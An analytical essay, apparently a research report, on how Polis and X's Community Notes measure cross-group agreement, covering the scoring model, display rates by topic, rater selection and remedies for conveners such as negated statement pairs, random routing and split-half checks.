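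They also warn about the word "representative". Imagine 100 Republicans who agree with one another on everything and 100 Democrats who do the same. The two groups have nothing in common except one opinion, shared by a single Republican and a single Democrat. Max-min agreement would rank that opinion first, with 1% support in each group, because every other opinion has 0% support in one of them. Anyone who saw the 1% would dismiss the result, so the danger arises when a report gives only the ranking.

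Connor concludes that the word "consensus" makes conflict disappear. Her main evidence is an experiment in which the Polis team gave Anthropic's model Claude material from the 2018 Bowling Green conversation and asked it for new statements likely to win consensus. One statement began, "Access to healthcare and economic opportunity is important for any community." Residents' own most popular statements were much sharper. One resident complained that too many developers "who benefit financially are calling the shots", and participants agreed by 143 votes to 4. Another wanted officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it.

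The contrast is a good argument against letting a language model write the consensus, although nobody voted on Claude's statements. It also weakens the charge against Polis itself, because the ordinary votes had revealed a conflict in which residents agreed with one another against developers, cable companies and some officials. Agreement among participants can be a sharp political demand when the people it targets are outside the conversation or too few to form a group.

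The developers reply that Polis maps opinion, showing divisions as well as agreement, and the records support them. Jigsaw's guide notes that the public report on Bowling Green highlighted areas of mixed opinion, and the county's later analysis names disputes over rent regulation, fluoride, nuclear energy and policing. Officials and journalists left out most of this when they repeated the 80% figure. Connor's criticism therefore applies better to how people present Polis results than to the results themselves, though the developers contributed to that presentation by choosing the word "consensus".

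Ovadya and Thorburn treat bridging as a way to allocate attention. A high score means that people on several sides should see an item, though the public may still be divided about the issue. Their definition, which Konya and colleagues quote, includes making space for "productive conflict", so hiding the conflict would be a failure of bridging. But attention is limited, and a county commission that spends its meeting on ten popular ideas has less time for rent regulation.

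In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use the term meta-consensus for agreement that does not hide the underlying conflict. People who disagree about what to do may still accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its factual beliefs are credible, or that the choice lies between certain options. A Polis map can help people see what they are arguing about, but two groups can appear on the same map while each thinks the other's views are contemptible, so a convener has to ask whether each group accepts the other's views as legitimate. The peacebuilders' demand that leaders recognise both sides' trauma comes close to such a question, and at least 90% of each group agreed with it while their governments and armed movements were still at war.

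## Community Notes and social media feeds

Community Notes applies a test similar to Polis's to notes on social media posts. A Polis conversation covers one topic and ends with a report, while Community Notes runs continuously and covers subjects from cryptocurrency scams to wars. Volunteers on X (formerly Twitter), called contributors, write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Meta and TikTok have since launched similar programmes (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*).

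Someone who sees a note under a politician's post may conclude that people on both sides think the post needs correcting. Whether that is right depends on who rated the note and how the score accounts for their disagreements. Readers can infer even less from the absence of a note, because X withholds about nine notes in ten.

### How the model scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that Twitter adopted. It turns each rating into a number (1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful, 0 for Not Helpful) and predicts that number as a sum of four parts:

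$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is high for people who rate most notes Helpful. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ are positions on a single line of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is its intercept $i_n$, the appeal that the other terms don't explain.

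The software looks for the intercepts and factors that best predict people's ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. It penalizes large values five times more heavily for intercepts than for factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can and gives a note a high intercept only when viewpoint can't account for its support.

The 2022 version displayed notes with an intercept of at least 0.40 and classified those at −0.08 or below as Not Helpful. Notes in between needed more ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes the models and checks that X's current software adds, including a limit on how far a note's factor can be from zero.

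Suppose the general mean is 0.30, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater sits at either −1 or +1. Ten people rate each of two notes. Leaving out the penalties, the model gives these results:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from raters at −1 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpful ratings from raters at +1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note factor | 0 | −0.50 |
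| Note intercept | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For Note B, the model predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for a rater at −1 and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for a rater at +1, which matches all ten ratings. Note B's average was high because eight of the ten raters were on one side, so it stays hidden while Note A is shown.

However, the two sides don't have to support a note equally. If five out of five raters at −1 and two out of five at +1 find a note helpful, its intercept is exactly 0.40. In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' rates minus the general mean, so strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. Under max-min agreement, the same note would score 0.40, compared with 0.80 for Note A.

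Community Notes doesn't sort raters into groups, so a rater at 0.1 counts as nearly neutral, whereas Polis would place that person wholly in one group or another. This avoids the jumps in score that regrouping caused in the BG2050 data. However, Community Notes has to represent all disagreement on one axis, while a Polis map has two.

### Raters and everyone else

Contributors choose which notes to rate, and most of them come across notes while using X normally. Wojcik and colleagues point out that an author's followers are therefore much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts.

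Raters also vary widely in how much they rate. Nudo and colleagues analysed 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025 and found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. The busiest raters were also more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran X's published code without a small fraction of the busiest raters, the set of displayed notes changed substantially. Leaving out these raters also removes a large share of all ratings, which could explain part of the change.

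The software also gives more influence to people who agree with its results. In the 2022 version, it first gave every note a provisional status, then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those statuses less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for people who had written notes, this removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filtering was meant to keep careless or hostile raters from affecting the scores, but it could also exclude people with an unusual outlook. The final score therefore measures agreement among raters the software kept partly because they tend to agree.

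New contributors can't write notes until enough of their ratings have agreed with the eventual consensus, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). This gives raters who want to write notes a reason to guess how others will rate a note and rate it the same way.

All this makes contributors a poor sample of X's users, let alone of the public. The best test of whether their agreement extends to others is to show the notes to people who have never rated any. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, did this with random samples of American users who weren't contributors. In December 2021 they compared notes picked by early versions of the bridging model with those picked by Twitter's previous rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In April 2022 they tested the final model on new notes.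 The table shows how many people found a note at least somewhat helpful.

| | Previous rule, December 2021 | Bridging model, December 2021 | Bridging model, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Independents | 41% | 51% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 47% | 48% |

Nearly half of Republicans found the notes helpful and fewer than 30% found them unhelpful, which is good evidence that the notes appealed to more than one side. The improvement over the previous rule is less certain, because the two December figures for Republicans have margins of error of 6 and 12 points.

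The two parties' rates still differed by 30 percentage points. If Democrats and Republicans were two opinion groups in Polis, these rates would give a consensus score of about 0.78 × 0.48 = 0.37, roughly half the cut-off in Anthropic's public exercise. The rates are averages over 46 notes, so some notes may have won a majority in both parties and others in only one.

The tested notes also differed from those that X displays. Some scored between 0.30 and the display threshold, which may have lowered the results. Wojcik and colleagues started with 103 notes and removed more than half, mostly because the original post was gone or made no sense out of context. They removed others because the post seemed harmful or, in three cases, because the note contained errors. These removals could have made the remaining notes more or less popular than the full set.

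### The notes that X withholds

By March 2025, contributors had written nearly 1.9 million notes. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that X had displayed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading and classed 3% as Not Helpful. The other 85% had no result because they lacked enough ratings from people with different views. Andreou and Sirivianos found a display rate of 10.85% in data from June 2026, though they counted notes slightly differently.

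The rate varies a lot by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keywords and calculated how far the notes on each topic lie, on average, from the middle of the main line of disagreement:

| Topic | Share of notes displayed | Average distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
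| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The displayed notes therefore give a misleading picture of what contributors worry about. Contributors wrote nearly 60% more notes on elections than on scams (about 127,500 versus 80,500), but X displayed fewer than half as many election notes as scam notes. The keywords were mostly English and matched only a fifth of all notes, so the shares are approximate.

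Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern around four national elections. In the United States in 2024, 6.9% of election notes were displayed, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gap was smaller in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). The rate was 39% for notes about scams and impersonation, which they identified with narrower keywords than Andreou and Sirivianos used.

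Display rates alone don't show why political notes fail. Raters may split along party lines over a good note, or political posts may attract more notes that contain arguments instead of corrections. Wojcik and colleagues anticipated the first possibility, warning that a system that depends on cross-party agreement could, in an extreme case, select good notes only on trivial topics. X has displayed thousands of notes about elections, so that extreme hasn't occurred, but the system clearly tends toward it.

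Some of the loss happens before anyone rates a note. X lets ordinary users request notes, and *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. Political posts were less likely than others to get any note. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, only 17% of posts with five or more requests eventually displayed a note.

Most people who see a misleading post see it before a note appears. In the first three months of 2025, half of the notes that were eventually shown appeared within about 15 hours of the original post. The typical wait after a note was submitted was nearly five hours, so much of the delay came before there was a note to rate. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours, which means most of the sharing is over by the time a typical note appears.

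### Agreement that doesn't last

X keeps recalculating scores as ratings come in, so a displayed note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10%) but later stopped displaying 30.2% of those, which left about 7% of all the notes on display.

The odds that a note would disappear were about 18% higher for politics notes and 17% higher for health notes than for notes on other subjects, and about 31% lower for science notes. Notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers also disappeared more often, so agreement was less durable on posts that many people were likely to see.

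One explanation is the winner's curse. Some notes with few ratings will pass the threshold because their first raters happened to like them, and later ratings will bring them back down even if nobody rates them unfairly.

Chuai and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that displaying a note polarises its ratings. They compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. The number of ratings rose by 39% after display, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were positive, even for the notes that disappeared. But raters who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, while those who had usually disagreed became less so. The second group gave only 8% of the ratings in this period. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without them, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

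This shows that a few opponents can have a large effect, as expected in a system that looks for support from both sides. It doesn't show that they rated unfairly, because removing a note's least sympathetic raters would tend to raise its score whether they were being partisan or had found a real fault. Both explanations probably account for some of the disappearances. In either case, the agreement that first put the note on display didn't extend to the wider set of people who rated it later. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that coordinated or biased raters can also distort the results.

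Evidence over a longer period is more encouraging. Twitter replaced its previous rule with the bridging model on 28 February 2022 and told contributors about the change. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after. Contributors and their notes became less divided into two camps, and a measure of how cleanly contributors split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, so people criticised each other more, but their criticism followed the division between the camps less closely. Polarisation also fell among contributors who were active in both periods, which makes it less likely that newcomers caused the decline.

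Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new rule gave people a reason to look past their usual loyalties when judging notes. They had no comparison group, and the programme was growing and changing at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. Their data also end in September 2022, when Community Notes was still small and mostly in English. The result is compatible with what Chuai and colleagues found, because ratings could become more partisan in the hours after a note appears while contributors overall become less partisan over several months.

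### A second line of disagreement

The model's single line captures a real political divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries, and it matched the main division in each. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. These sides are unlikely to be chance groupings like those Polis can produce in a crowd without real divisions.

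People can also disagree in ways that cut across left and right. To find out whether one line is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two lines to 213 million ratings from 1.07 million raters. They also hid some ratings and tested how well models with different numbers of lines predicted them. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoints in the model, 0.309 with one line, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second line reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first did, and a third line barely reduced it.

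The second line might only have reflected which topics a person rates. To rule this out, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using ratings of notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict the ratings they had left out. The second line improved these predictions even more than the first did. Evidently, a person's votes on other subjects help predict how they will rate a vaccine note, beyond what their position on the first line can predict.

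They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This is plausible, but they did not measure trust directly, and part of the line may reflect region or language. Notes on Israel and Gaza spread out about as much on the second line as on the first. This may help explain why they have the lowest display rate, even though they are less divided on the first line than notes on immigration.

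A note might correct a vaccine claim by citing a government health agency. Democrats and Republicans who trust the agency find the note helpful, and those who distrust it don't. A model that places raters on a single left-right line would score the note as moderately helpful and not divisive. Polis's plot of consensus and divisive statements can mislead in the same way.

Community Notes that divide raters little along the main line of disagreement but strongly along a second one rarely reach readers. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the main line, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by their distance from the middle of the second line. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

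Adding a second line to the model would not close this gap, because a two-line model gives the outlying notes similarly low intercepts. The current rule would still withhold them, and some may be less helpful. The second line would, however, show that a particular set of people supports them. X would then have to decide how to use that information. It could make its rule stricter by requiring agreement across both lines, or looser by accepting agreement across either one. For now, displayed notes have usually avoided splitting raters on trust as well as politics, which makes the agreement behind them broader than the model's single line suggests and also narrows the range of notes displayed.

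### From corrections to whole feeds

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) offers a good defence of withholding divisive notes. It considers a false claim that one group tends to believe and another tends to doubt. If only the believers like a reply, it probably doesn't correct the claim. If only the doubters like it, it may be accurate but won't change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups like is likely to be a real correction that the believers will accept.

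The Birdwatch survey gives this argument some support. In April 2022, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. On this view, bridging is a way to choose persuasive corrections, and the notes X displays don't need to represent public opinion or cover every topic equally.

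The defence is much weaker for a feed, because a feed determines what people see. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) studied 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging ranking raised the quality of the websites near the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

Ranking links by their appeal across groups can remove a disputed subject from a feed without any rule against politics. Suppose a feed has room for 50 links, and 50 links about recipes and pets each appeal to at least 70% of people on both sides. The best link about abortion appeals to 60% on both sides. Even if it is the fairest article anyone has shared on the subject, it ranks 51st, so neither it nor any other link about abortion appears. The feed would look harmonious because it left out a subject on which people disagree.

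"Censors" is a strong word for this, since users can still find the links on the site. But few people scroll to the bottom of a feed, so a low position can have much the same effect. A platform might reasonably accept losing some political material in exchange for higher-quality websites. Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account if a platform wants to keep them all represented. The comparison between recipes and abortion also applies to Polis when a conversation mixes easy subjects with hard ones, as in Bowling Green, where residents voted on museums and rent regulation in the same list.

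### What a missing note tells a reader

An ordinary user can't tell why a post has no note. The post may be accurate, or it may be misleading and lack a note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated the note, raters disagreed about it, or X showed it briefly and then withdrew it.

In small languages, a shortage of raters can keep more notes from being displayed than disagreement among raters does. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. X had displayed 7.8% of them, below the worldwide rate, but a typical Greek note had received 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the worldwide rate. A Greek reader who took a missing note as a sign that raters disagreed, or that the post was accurate, would often be wrong.

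Readers may well take the absence of a note as a sign of accuracy. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. Public trust in the notes could strengthen this effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, says in *The trust consensus paradox* that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, although the system is weak on polarising content.

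The full report of a Polis conversation includes the divisive statements, so readers can check whether a summary has left them out. X also publishes its unresolved notes in large data files, and contributors can see them under posts. Other users don't see these notes, so a disputed election claim can look the same to them as an undisputed post.

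## Correcting the statement pool and the votes collected

No scoring formula can recover votes on a statement that nobody wrote, so a convener has to deal with such gaps before or during the voting. Most ways of doing so add statements, which use up participants' patience. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per person. At that rate, doubling the median pool would cut the average number of votes per statement from 79 to about 45. The remedies that demand more of participants are therefore best kept for statements likely to end up in the headline.

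### Seeds and prompts

A sampling frame is the list from which someone draws a sample. For seed statements, it could be a list of the known disputes on a topic, with a source for each. mydem0cracy.ca's *Methodology* describes a simple version, used in a Canadian consultation on electoral reform. The consultation took its seeds from MPs' reports on their town hall meetings and linked to the reports, so anyone could check which positions were missing. The reports covered only points that people raised at the meetings and MPs wrote down, so a better frame would add sources such as interest groups' submissions and old survey questions.

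The convener then writes at least one statement for each side of each dispute, asks someone on that side whether the wording is fair, and publishes the frame with the seeds. This limits the convener's slant and puts unpopular positions to a vote. In the British conversation on political campaigning, for example, most of the case for deregulation came from the seeds. Huang and colleagues tagged possible seeds by type, such as rights or existential risk, and aimed for a fairly even spread. Their 21 seeds were varied, but none covered what an AI should do when honesty conflicts with kindness.

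A full set of seeds takes research and leaves participants less to add. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* recommends leaving gaps because they encourage people to write. A convener could compromise by holding back a random third of the seeds, then releasing any that participants haven't raised themselves after a few days. This would also show which disputes people bring up unprompted, although the late seeds would get fewer votes.

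The prompt also affects which statements people submit. The Computational Democracy Project suggests open questions such as "What should we start, stop, or continue doing?", which people can answer with things everyone wants. In a second prompt, organizers could ask for "something you believe that many people here would reject", in case participants are holding back opinions they expect others to vote down.

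There seems to be no published test of such a prompt, but one would be easy to run. The convener could show each prompt to a random half of participants and record which prompt produced each statement. If the second prompt drew much more disagreement, the usual prompt must be leaving out opinions that people are willing to share. The second prompt would also attract more provocation, so moderators would have more to read. They would need to follow the guidance in the Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* and keep opinions that seem extreme unless they are abusive or hateful.

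### One principle, five statements

Participants in Anthropic's public exercise submitted rules such as "Ai should not lie", and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between honesty and other principles. The table uses invented percentages to show what a few extra statements could have revealed.

| Version | Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The AI should be honest. | 90% | 4% | 6% |
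| Negation | The AI does not need to be honest. | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Trade-off | The AI should be honest even when the truth will upset the user. | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Easy case | A user asks if a business plan is sound. It has a fatal error. The AI should say so. | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Hard case | A man with dementia asks where his late wife is. The AI should tell him she died. | 46% | 46% | 8% |

The negation measures acquiescence in the same way as the survey experiments did. The software randomly chooses which version each participant sees, so nobody sees both. Assuming acquiescence is equally strong for both versions,

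$$\text{support} = \frac{90 + 82}{2} = 86\%, \qquad \text{acquiescence} = \frac{90 - 82}{2} = 4 \text{ points}$$

The two versions have to be exact opposites. "The AI should be dishonest" would not work, because someone who thinks honesty is optional would reject both that statement and the principle. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists double negatives among the wordings that make questions harder to understand. Disagreeing with a statement that contains "not" is a double negative, so a convener should test the pairs on a few people first.

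Pairing statements with their negated versions estimates acquiescence more precisely for a whole conversation than for one statement. With 40 votes on each version of one statement, the margin of error would be about 8 points, larger than the 2.5 to 7.5 points of acquiescence that the survey experiments suggest. Averaging over 20 pairs would reduce the margin to about 2 points. Pairing also lets a view that both groups reject reach the consensus list in its negated form.

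Standard Polis treats the two versions as unrelated statements and may show both to the same person, so the convener would have to modify the software. Cruz and colleagues generally prefer to show people both versions and ask which is more likely to be true. A convener could adapt this for Polis by asking participants which version is closer to their view and recording the answer as agree or disagree with the original. Participants would have more to read, but they couldn't answer just by saying yes.

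The trade-off version addresses agreement that doesn't require people to give anything up, like much of the agreement in Bowling Green. There is strong evidence that naming a trade-off changes people's answers. Support for war in Iraq fell by 25 points when Pew mentioned heavy casualties. One of the seed statements in Anthropic's exercise already had this form: the AI should protect free speech "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content".

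Moderators might reject trade-off statements because The Computational Democracy Project's guidance includes a rule against combining ideas. But a trade-off statement makes a single claim about which of two things should take priority, so the moderation rules should explicitly allow it.

The writer still chooses which downside to mention and can turn people against almost any idea by naming a frightening one. It is fairer to include the opposite trade-off too, such as "The AI should avoid upsetting the user even when that means hiding the truth." If many people agree with both statements, the convener learns that those people haven't settled on a priority.

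Participants split evenly on the hard case even though 90% support the principle. If the same 100 people voted on both, at most 10 of the 46 who would not tell the man didn't support the principle. So at least 36 people want an honest AI but don't want it to give the honest answer here. If two groups both voted as in the table, the principle would score 0.81, well above the cut-off for Anthropic's public constitution, and the hard case would score 0.21.

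Those 36 people need not be inconsistent. Some may think that changing the subject isn't dishonest, while others may think it is dishonest but kind. The convener can separate these explanations by asking one group of participants whether honesty requires the AI to tell him, and another group whether the AI should tell him. A developer could clear up disagreement about what counts as dishonest by defining honesty more precisely, but would have to choose a side on whether kindness can justify dishonesty.

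Cases can come from real events or from a language model, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used both. Having a model write cases that separate two policies finds hard cases efficiently but is a poor way to find typical ones. In the study's human test of campus speech policies, each participant judged 20 cases against two policies, which typically took 18 minutes and paid $6. At that rate, having 30 people judge each of 20 policies would take 300 participants and $1,800 in payments.

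### Moderation and the author's vote

A published moderation log would show when and why each statement was rejected, who rejected it and which statement, if any, replaced it. Polis exports usually leave this information out. Replacements matter because moderators sometimes improve statements instead of removing them. Huang and colleagues, for example, changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

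The log makes it possible to check whether moderation removed disagreement. A second moderator could judge a random sample of the submissions without seeing the first moderator's decisions, which would show how much the decisions depend on who moderates. A small panel could also vote on a random sample of the rejected statements. That would fill the largest gap in Gelauff's evidence, since most rejected statements never reached a vote.

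Simon Wright, who has used Polis in New Zealand, describes manual moderation as difficult and time-consuming, and writing down reasons adds to the work. At ten seconds per submission, giving reasons for the 659 submissions to the British campaigning conversation would have added almost two hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a public consultation. Moderators can withhold the text of abusive or private submissions and publish only their number and the reason.

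Ending the automatic agree vote is easier. Polis could show authors their own statement as an ordinary card and let them vote or skip it. Gelauff had to predict how authors would have voted, but Polis could then record their actual votes. Authors would have one more vote to cast per statement, and some will leave before casting it. The change matters most for paired negations written by the convener, because Polis would otherwise record the convener as agreeing with both.

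### A random share of routing

Weighted routing leaves unpopular statements with few votes, especially from small groups. To correct this, Polis could use its usual formula for, say, 70% of the cards, choose the other 30% at random from the whole pool, and record which cards were random. Earlier votes would not affect which statements appeared on the random cards, so the votes on those cards would provide a check on the rest.

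Blair and colleagues provide some support for this. In their tests, the Polis score held up better when votes were missing at random than under simulated routing. They also calculated how many participants are enough to estimate their pairwise disagreement score accurately. That number grows slowly as statements are added, but when rarely shown statements are the limiting factor, halving the chance that a participant votes on them multiplies the number by eight. This is a worst-case guarantee for a different score, but it shows why the least-seen statements need attention.

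Showing a share of the cards at random may still not give every group enough votes. In a conversation with 10,000 votes and 128 statements, both close to the median, making 30% of the cards random gives each statement about 23 random votes. A group with a fifth of the participants casts about five of those. Choosing cards to fill that group's gaps would help, but its members cast only 2,000 votes in total, enough for 20 votes on each of 100 statements. Even with 20 votes, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. A convener who wants reliable results for small groups needs more participants or a shorter list of statements.

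Random cards also make the opinion groups form more slowly. The Computational Democracy Project explains in its FAQ that consensus statements carry less information about who belongs in which group, and showing a share of cards at random would direct more votes to those statements. Participants would also see badly written statements more often, unless moderators had removed them first.

### The months without weighted routing

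Gelauff points out that the bug that made routing uniform from March 2025 to July 2026 created a natural experiment. If routing causes the 14-point gap in majority agreement between participants' statements and opening seeds, the gap should have shrunk in March 2025 and widened again after July 2026. A gradual change in topics or conveners would be unlikely to produce both shifts.

The 2025–26 conversations may cover different topics from earlier ones, so pooling them and comparing the two periods isn't enough. A better comparison uses as a control conversations in which people voted on nearly every statement. Routing hardly matters in those conversations, so if the gap shrank only in the open-ended ones, routing is the likely cause. If the gap stayed the same in both kinds, the more likely explanation is what conveners and participants choose to write.

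Routing could also have changed what participants wrote, by showing them mostly agreeable examples. To separate this from its effect on who voted, researchers could take statements from both periods, matched by topic, and show them in random order to new voters. If these voters agreed more with the statements written under weighted routing, routing had probably influenced what participants wrote. If they agreed equally with both sets, any difference in the original votes came from who saw the statements or who took part.

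Dates alone don't show which routing a conversation used, because many conveners run their own copies of the software, and some copies may never have had the bug. Researchers would have to infer the routing rule by checking whether new and popular statements received more than their share of votes. Other changes to routing could complicate this check. For example, Polis's co-founder, posting on GitHub as colinmegill, proposed letting participants choose priority topics and using their choices in routing.

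There may also be too few conversations. If the gap varies by 15 points between conversations, which is a guess, then 20 suitable conversations from each period would give the estimated change a margin of error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to show whether routing explains most of the 14-point gap, but not whether it explains two or three points of it.

### Recruiting a sample

An open link attracts people who already care about the issue or belong to the same networks. A convener can instead invite a random sample of residents, or pay a survey company to recruit participants who match the population, as Huang and colleagues did. Barry's *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies* sets out six ways to combine Polis with citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lottery. If assembly members and people who joined through an open link voted on the same statements,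 differences between their results would suggest how much the open link affects the outcome.

Individual invitations also help with two other problems. Polis identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can count as two participants. Only about 8.5% of participants are known to return for a second session, so most people never see statements added after their visit. A convener who invites a sample can collect statements first, then close submissions and invite the whole sample back to vote on a short final list.

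Recruiting a sample costs money, and many of the people invited will decline. Paid panels bring in some careless respondents. A sample also lacks the publicity of an open consultation, so a city may reasonably want to run both and report the results separately.

### Manufactured division

The main objection to these remedies is that a convener who looks for conflict will find it. Someone who writes ten cases like the one about the man with dementia could report that the public is bitterly divided about honest AI, even if nearly everyone agrees about the answers they want in everyday use. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* warns that the choice of cases embeds assumptions about which situations are worth representing.

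Contested statements can also change the opinion groups. Blair and colleagues assume that more contentious issues naturally attract more statements, which makes the pool a reasonable guide to how opinion divides. That assumption would fail if the convener added ten seed statements about one dispute. The main axis of the map could shift towards that dispute, and Polis would then report groups that the convener had partly created.

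The best reply is to report results along with the frame, meaning the set of cases that was sampled. Suppose a developer randomly samples 50 real requests from last month in which honesty matters, and at least 80% of participants agree about the right answer to 45 of them (these numbers are also invented). A convener could report consensus by using only those 45 requests, or division by using only the other five. "People agreed on 45 of 50 requests sampled from last month's use" is accurate, and readers can judge whether last month's use is the right frame.

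They may disagree about that, because a frame based on frequency gives little weight to rare, high-stakes cases. The developer can add a separate set of hard cases, label it as deliberately chosen, and exclude it from the 45-in-50 figure. Answers to these cases would still show where people disagree and how strongly each group leans, but not how common such disagreements are.

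## Correcting the scores and the report

Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis of the votes after a conversation closes, because the automatic report shows only the software's state at the time of export. They can clean the data first and say which results they chose to emphasise. A Python program called Red Dwarf reproduces the Polis calculations, so they don't need to write all the code themselves. Two related platforms, Agora and Voxit, already use it to form their opinion groups.

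### What to print beside the list

The easiest correction is to publish more of the results. A chart of every statement's agreement rate in each group shows whether the ten listed statements are typical or exceptional. Reporting how many statements were submitted, admitted, scored, and listed shows how much selection came before the list.

Shared rejections need a score of their own, because the consensus formula puts them at the bottom. The convener can apply the same formula to disagree votes:

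$$\text{shared rejection} = \prod_{g} \frac{\text{disagrees}_g + 1}{\text{votes}_g + 2}$$

If 90% of each of two groups reject a statement proposing the sale of public housing, it scores about 0.81 for shared rejection, compared with 0.01 for consensus. The report can then list it next to the statements both groups agreed with.

For divisive statements, the gap between the groups' agreement rates is easier to understand than the extremity scale in the automatic report. It does miss statements that split every group down the middle, so these need a separate heading. With invented figures, a short report on housing might look like this:

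| Statement | Tenants who agree | Landlords who agree | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flats should have step-free access | 85% | 80% | Shared support |
| The city should sell its public housing | 10% | 10% | Shared rejection |
| The city should cap rents | 95% | 10% | Divided between groups |
| The city should allow ten-storey blocks | 50% | 50% | Divided within groups |

The convener should set the thresholds for each heading before looking at the votes. Statements with many passes should be listed separately, since 10% agreement can mean 90% opposition or widespread uncertainty. Someone will still quote a single number from the report, and "Both groups supported 30 of the 100 statements and rejected 12" is harder to misuse than a list of the ten top-ranked statements, although both counts depend on which statements people wrote.

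### Checking for luck

Statements reach the top of a ranking partly by luck, and the convener can measure how much luck contributed by splitting the participants randomly in half. The convener uses the first half's votes to form the groups and select the top ten statements. The convener then places each person in the second half in the group whose members voted most like them, and reports how much the second half agreed with those ten statements.

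In the earlier example, 200 statements all have 60% support in both groups, and each statement has 15 votes from each group. The top ten would show about 85% agreement in the half used to select them. In the other half, their agreement would average about 60%, which is their true level of support. The ten statements have about 150 votes in total in that half, so the average has a margin of error of about 8 points.

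The split makes the scores of individual statements less precise, because each statement has only about 15 votes in the second half, which gives a margin of error of about 25 points. A convener can partly compensate by repeating the split a hundred times and counting how often each statement makes the top ten. A statement that appears in 95 of the lists is securely in the top ten, while one that appears in 40 probably made the first list by chance.

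The convener should group people without using their votes on the statement being scored. Otherwise those votes help determine the groups, which is how Bayrou came to rank 11th in the French election data. Both halves also come from the same crowd and voted on the same pool of statements, so the check can't detect biased recruitment or missing statements.

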